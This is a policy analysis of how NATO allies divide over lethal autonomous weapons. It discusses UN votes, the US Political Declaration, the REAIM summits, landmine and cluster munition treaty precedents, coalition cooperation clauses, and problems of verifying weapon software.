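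The protocol on blinding lasers is a useful precedent. Governments banned the lasers without waiting for soldiers to be blinded, even though humanitarian law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. But blinding lasers are a fairly narrow kind of weapon, and armies gave up little by renouncing them. Engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapons, and some weapons with autonomous functions already protect ships from missiles, so a ban has to specify particular uses.

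A ban on unpredictable weapons should be the easiest to agree on, because the ICRC regards a system whose effects nobody can foresee as already unlawful, and on that view law-abiding states would give up nothing. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC reported wide support for this ban in the group, yet the final elements do not include it. One plausible reason is that "unpredictable" is hard to define. Every weapon sometimes misses, and software trained on images will always make some mistakes that its developers did not expect. NATO's own definition of an autonomous system includes a "potentially unpredictable course of action". A drone that takes an unexpected route around a hill fits this definition without endangering anyone, while one that selects an unexpected target might be illegal. A workable ban would therefore have to cover unpredictability in what a weapon hits, not in how it gets there.

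The United States and Russia also make the factual claim that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. This may be true of a munition that recognises a radar more reliably than a tired crew does, but no government has published a fair comparison of people and software that would show it. Even if one did, some new rules could still be justified, because a weapon that spares more civilians in an open desert could still need a limit on its use in a town.

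## What would voluntary rules, or a treaty that only some allies join, change?

The drafting mandate of November 2026 could end in a voluntary text, or in a deadlock that leads the more willing states to write a treaty elsewhere, without the United States and Russia. Voluntary rules on military AI have existed since 2023, and there is no good public evidence that they have changed what any armed force does. A treaty would probably change more, but NATO would then have some members that had renounced a weapon and others that still used it, as it already does with landmines and cluster munitions.

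### How the allies vote

On 6 November 2025 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons and took separate votes on eleven of its paragraphs. The UN record of each country's votes shows in detail how NATO members divide.

The adopted text is the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In one paragraph, the Assembly notes the secretary-general's calls for negotiations on a legally binding instrument. In another, it asks the parties to the CCW to work towards completing their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The table compares votes on these paragraphs and on the whole resolution. Its last column shows who had joined a voluntary declaration from the February 2026 REAIM summit, as listed in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) by Spain's Foreign Ministry.

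| Ally | Note the calls for a binding instrument | Complete the elements, with a view to negotiations | Whole resolution | Joined the 2026 REAIM declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against | No |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| Poland | Abstained | For | Abstained | No |
| Latvia, Lithuania | Abstained | Abstained | For | No |
| Romania | Abstained | Abstained | For | Yes |
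| Estonia, Slovakia, Montenegro, North Macedonia | For | For | For | No |
| The other 22 | For | For | For | Yes |

Six allies withheld their support, even though "noting" a call commits a government to almost nothing. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained on both paragraphs but voted for the whole resolution, so they seem willing to keep talking but wary of where the talks might lead. Türkiye abstained on all eleven paragraphs. It had also abstained on the first such resolution in 2023, according to the United Nations.

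The United States voted for seven of the eleven paragraphs, including one that warns of an arms race. It opposed the references to a binding instrument, consultations in New York and future negotiations, as well as the request to put the subject on the next year's agenda. It also voted against a separate resolution on military AI, whose main practical step was a three-day exchange of views. It had supported a similar resolution in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's objection to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control".

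Belgium is at the other end of the alliance. It was the only NATO member among the sponsors listed in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the only one among the seven states that pressed for a quick, binding protocol in November 2026.

Most allies fall between Belgium and the United States, and their votes are weak evidence of what they would sign. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a very short digest of a Guardian report, names Britain, France and Germany among the states that resisted being bound at the November conference. All three had voted for both paragraphs a year earlier. Automated Decision Research records that even the 42 states that declared themselves ready for negotiations in September 2025 asked for "an instrument", which need not be a treaty.

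Allied legislators have gone further than most of their governments. In 2024 the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of the allies' national parliaments, adopted a resolution reaffirming the need for a convention on lethal autonomous weapons. The Assembly is formally separate from NATO and can't bind the North Atlantic Council or any government. Its resolution matters mainly because many of its members would have to approve a treaty at home.

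### The American declaration

The United States offered a voluntary alternative in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and revised it that November. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most NATO members but not Russia or China.

The revised declaration lists ten measures. Endorsing states should take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI lawful, and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons. They should train people to understand a system's limits and guard against automation bias. They should test each system for its well-defined uses throughout its life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Other measures cover bias and documentation that auditors can follow. Governments also pledge to release "appropriate" information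 about how they carry out the measures.

Much of this resembles NATO's six principles and is just as general. None of the measures requires a person to approve a strike or limits how long a weapon may search, so an army could comply with all ten and still launch the munition that searches a ten-kilometre square for an hour. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November revision dropped that passage.

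The declaration's status is now uncertain. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. The text has no expiry date, so an endorsement stands until a government withdraws it. But the work depended heavily on American leadership, and the current administration has shown little public sign of wanting to provide it.

### Three summits and a shrinking list

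The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also produce voluntary texts. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares the three summits held so far. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the "Call to Action" from The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China.

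The United States and China both declined to sign a joint declaration on military use of AI at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed there, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Spain's list of signatories had grown to 45 by July. It includes 24 of NATO's 32 members and nuclear-armed Pakistan. Australia and Britain, the United States' partners in AUKUS, both signed.

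The text has 20 principles. Among other things, signatories affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. They also encourage one another to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide what to share.

Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported from the summit that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign. That may explain why Poland and the Baltic states did not sign, since they depend on American military support and may not have wanted to join a declaration that the United States had just refused. It can't be the whole explanation, because Finland and Romania did sign.

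An expert commission attached to REAIM made five main recommendations in 2025, and RSIS found only two of them in the A Coruña text. The missing three were a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The summit also ended without an announcement of a fourth summit.

### Has either changed practice?

It is hard to name a weapon that a government redesigned, delayed or cancelled because of the Political Declaration or REAIM. The clearest result of the REAIM summits is diplomatic. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI, and the 2025 resolution led to plans for an exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. Such meetings may be useful, but they do not by themselves change how governments test weapons.

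One reason for the lack of evidence is that the leading endorsers had already adopted similar rules. The Pentagon had a directive of its own and tenets for responsible AI before it asked anyone else to sign a declaration, so it could endorse the measures without changing anything. GAO also found gaps in how Pentagon projects apply those tenets, which suggests that a government's signature may not affect how engineers work.

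The declaration could matter more for a small country that had no policy on military AI before signing. Its defence ministry could use the ten measures as a checklist, and working groups could supply templates for legal reviews or tests. This is plausible, but showing it would require comparing such countries' procedures before and after they signed, and the declaration has no reporting system that would make this easy.

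Voluntary rules are also easy to abandon. The United States endorsed the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024, then declined the next one without giving notice or asking Congress. American diplomats in Geneva praised how easily such rules can be revised. That is an advantage, but so far governments have used it more to write new texts than to check whether anyone follows the old ones.

### Cluster munitions and the cooperation clause

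The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions both began after the CCW failed to produce a ban. Canada led the negotiations on anti-personnel mines from 1996, and Norway led those on cluster munitions from 2007. The willing states negotiated outside the CCW, where no single objector could stop them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written after the conference in November 2026, concluded that states would now have to do the same for autonomous weapons.

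Cluster munitions scatter bomblets, some of which do not explode on impact but kill civilians later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer, and forbids its parties to help anyone else with these activities. Lithuania left in March 2025, which left 23 NATO members in the convention and nine outside it, including the United States, Poland and Türkiye.

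Several allies of the United States wanted to be sure that joining the Convention on Cluster Munitions would not prevent them from fighting beside American troops. Article 21 allows a party to take part in military operations with a state that might use cluster munitions, but the party must tell that state about its own obligations under the convention and make its best efforts to discourage the use of these weapons.

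Under the article, a party still may not develop, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons itself. Nor may it "expressly request" their use where the choice of munition is within its exclusive control. A Dutch officer could ask an American battery to stop a column and leave the choice of shell to the Americans, but would breach the article by asking for cluster shells if the choice were the officer's alone. In a coalition, very few choices belong exclusively to one country, so the limit on requests rarely applies.

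Canada's law interprets the clause very broadly. Since 2014 it has allowed Canadian personnel in combined operations to direct or authorise activities that may involve another state's use of cluster munitions. Canada's chief negotiator of the convention left government service in protest at the planned law. Human Rights Watch argues that Article 21 permits joint operations but never deliberate assistance. The convention has no court to settle the disagreement, so allies have operated under both readings.

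### Landmines and five departures

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines and has no equivalent of Article 21. Its parties may not assist anyone "in any way" with a prohibited activity. Britain, Canada and some other allies therefore declared that merely taking part in an operation with a non-party was not assistance. By the end of 2012 every NATO member except the United States had joined the treaty, and the alliance continued to function.

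The parties to the treaty never fully agreed on what this meant for bases. Norway had the United States remove the American mines stored on its territory, while Germany held that those on German soil were outside its jurisdiction and control.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty. The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five countries border Russia, which never joined, and they argued that the Russian threat had grown. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

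This put troops who already work together in the same units under different rules. Canada leads NATO's multinational force in Latvia, Germany the one in Lithuania and Britain the one in Estonia. All three stayed in the treaty when their host countries gave notice that they would leave. If Lithuania laid mines in front of a position that German troops were helping to hold, those troops could fight there, but their engineers could not plan the minefield or carry the mines.

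The withdrawals show that governments can abandon a binding rule when they feel seriously threatened. But unlike with a voluntary rule, each of the five governments had to put the question to its parliament, explain itself publicly and wait six months. Under the treaty, a state that is at war when the six months end must also wait until the war is over, so it cannot leave because the fighting has turned against it.

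### What a split would mean for shared systems

Suppose the 26 allies that supported noting the calls for a binding instrument joined a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people, and the other six stayed out. A split of this size is plausible given the votes, although they can't be used to predict it. The drafters could include a cooperation clause like Article 21 or only a general ban on assistance.

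| What allies share | With a cooperation clause | With only a ban on assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Members could host or live beside non-members' forces, but might still disagree about storing the weapon | The same disagreement, and a permissive host would have a weaker defence |
| Data | General sharing would be allowed; picking out a person for a banned weapon might not be | Members would have to define which data count as assistance |
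| Software | Members could not help to build the banned weapon, but could share software with other uses | Similar, with more legal risk for whoever supplies target recognition |
| Command posts | Members' officers could command mixed forces, but not request the weapon if the choice was theirs alone | Officers would need national instructions on which orders to avoid |

Bases would be harder to manage than they were with mines. Norway could ask an ally to remove its mines, but an autonomous gun may be unlawful for treaty members only in one of its modes. The host would have to allow the gun but forbid that mode. If infantry attacked and the American crew switched the mode on, soldiers from member states would be defended by a mode their own governments had renounced. A cooperation clause would probably cover those soldiers, but not a sergeant among them who switched the mode on.

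Article 21 fits data links badly because it covers requests from one officer to another. A networked radar or camera sends every track to every connected weapon without requesting anything, and its owner may not know which weapons acted on the data. A treaty member could attach a condition to its data, such as "not for autonomous attacks on people", which the non-member's system would have to follow. This would require a machine-readable caveat of the kind Oktenli proposes.

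Software raises the same problem earlier, during development. An engineer who improves the recognition of people in surveillance images may also be improving a weapon that targets people. If the AUKUS partners retrained a shared model during an exercise, the model could be in an American weapon later that day, even if Australia or Britain had complied with the treaty. Contracts could limit such reuse, but a ban on sharing any software that might help such weapons would end most joint work on drones.

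At a command post, a general from a member state could follow the Canadian approach and order an effect while leaving the choice of weapon to a non-member state's forces. This keeps the coalition together, but the treaty would do little to protect the people under attack, since the same gun would fire at them on the same general's order. A stricter clause could require the general to exclude the banned mode from any attack over which the general has authority, even if others share that authority.

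### If rivals stay out

Opponents of a treaty argue that Russia would not join, or would join and cheat, and that its neighbours would then face weapons they had denied themselves. The landmine withdrawals are good evidence that frontline governments take this argument seriously. Five allies have already left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's broad definition.

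How much a member gives up depends on what the treaty bans. Interceptors that shoot down drones and missiles defend against the most urgent threat, and neither of the main two-tier proposals would prohibit them. Ukraine's drones also do a great deal of damage to targets that people have chosen. The main loss would be weapons that hold ground against infantry when there are too few soldiers to watch it, much as mines do. Estonia or Poland could reasonably want an exception for these weapons, though Belgium might reasonably reply that it would remove most of the ban.

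Drafters could also make the promise conditional. Many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas in war, reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. A similar reservation would reassure governments near Russia. However, it suits rules that protect soldiers better than rules that protect civilians, because an army's violation doesn't make it more acceptable to send an unreliable weapon into a village on its side.

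### Verifying a setting

Arms inspectors have usually had something to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Any trained expert could check the result. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a neural network, but their methods don't yet produce results that all experts would accept.

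An inspector might confirm that a drone requires an operator to approve every target, but its owner could load different software hours later. A cryptographic hash would show whether the approved version was still installed, though only on the drones that the owner chose to present.

Part of the problem is easier than Fujimoto and Benz's argument suggests, because their argument covers the whole behaviour of advanced AI models. A treaty on autonomous weapons might raise narrower questions, such as whether a munition has a mode for attacking people or a timer that stops its search. Testers can often answer these without understanding all of the software. After an attack, wreckage and surviving logs can also help to show what the weapon did.

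The earlier treaties also did not depend on strict inspection. Parties to the landmine and cluster munition treaties submit annual reports, which campaign groups compare with evidence from the field. A hidden stockpile would be hard to find, yet parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines and all the cluster munitions they had declared. Some parties might have given up the weapons anyway, but Britain used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 and had destroyed its entire stockpile by 2013, which looks like a real change of policy.

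Reports and outside monitoring would work less well for software, which leaves no stockpile to photograph. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and discuss confidence-building measures as another way to reduce risk. These measures rely on transparency and cooperation rather than agreed limits on weapons. NATO members could try them among themselves first. They have common test ranges and some reason to trust one another, so an ally could let others test a drone's modes without handing over its source code. Success would help a commander who needs to know what an ally's drone is set to do, though it would not show that the same checks would work on Russia.

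### Do bans restrain states that never join?

Supporters of a treaty hope it would influence even the governments that rejected it. The American record on landmines gives them some support. The United States never joined the Ottawa treaty, but it stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and has barely used them since the 1991 Gulf War. The norm also influenced manufacturers. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced it would stop producing them, citing falling orders and the political climate.

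These restraints weakened when a large war made the weapons useful again. Russia has used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. The United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023, and Cluster Munition Monitor, a campaign group's annual survey, reported that some passed through Germany, which is a party to the convention. In November 2024 the United States also approved sending Ukraine anti-personnel mines. It had fought few wars after 1991 in which it badly needed mines, so its earlier restraint may have had less to do with the treaty than supporters think.

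A norm against some autonomous weapons would face stronger pressure from the start, because armies are buying drones in large numbers and expect to depend on them. It may have the best chance of succeeding through buyers' demands. If most European governments refused to buy munitions that lack a way to limit attacks on people, an American company might build the limits into every model to avoid the expense of maintaining two versions, although the Pentagon could still order a version without them.

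### Would common rules make joint operations easier?

If all 32 allies accepted the same specific rules, a commander would have fewer national differences to remember, and companies could design for one standard. A treaty that only some joined would simplify some relationships between allies and complicate others.

The 32 allies form 496 pairs. If 26 allies joined a treaty, 325 pairs would consist of two members and 15 of two non-members. The remaining 156, nearly a third, would pair a member with a non-member. That may still be an improvement on today's mixture of national policies, many of which nobody has written down in enough detail to compare. But this count gives every ally equal weight, and the United States, as a non-member, would be in 26 of the mixed pairs. Since it supplies much of NATO's command, intelligence and air power, almost any large operation would involve both members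 and non-members.

Even between members, a treaty would help only if it set specific rules, such as requiring human approval for any strike aimed at people. A non-member could also agree to follow such a rule during a particular operation or while its weapons used a member's data.
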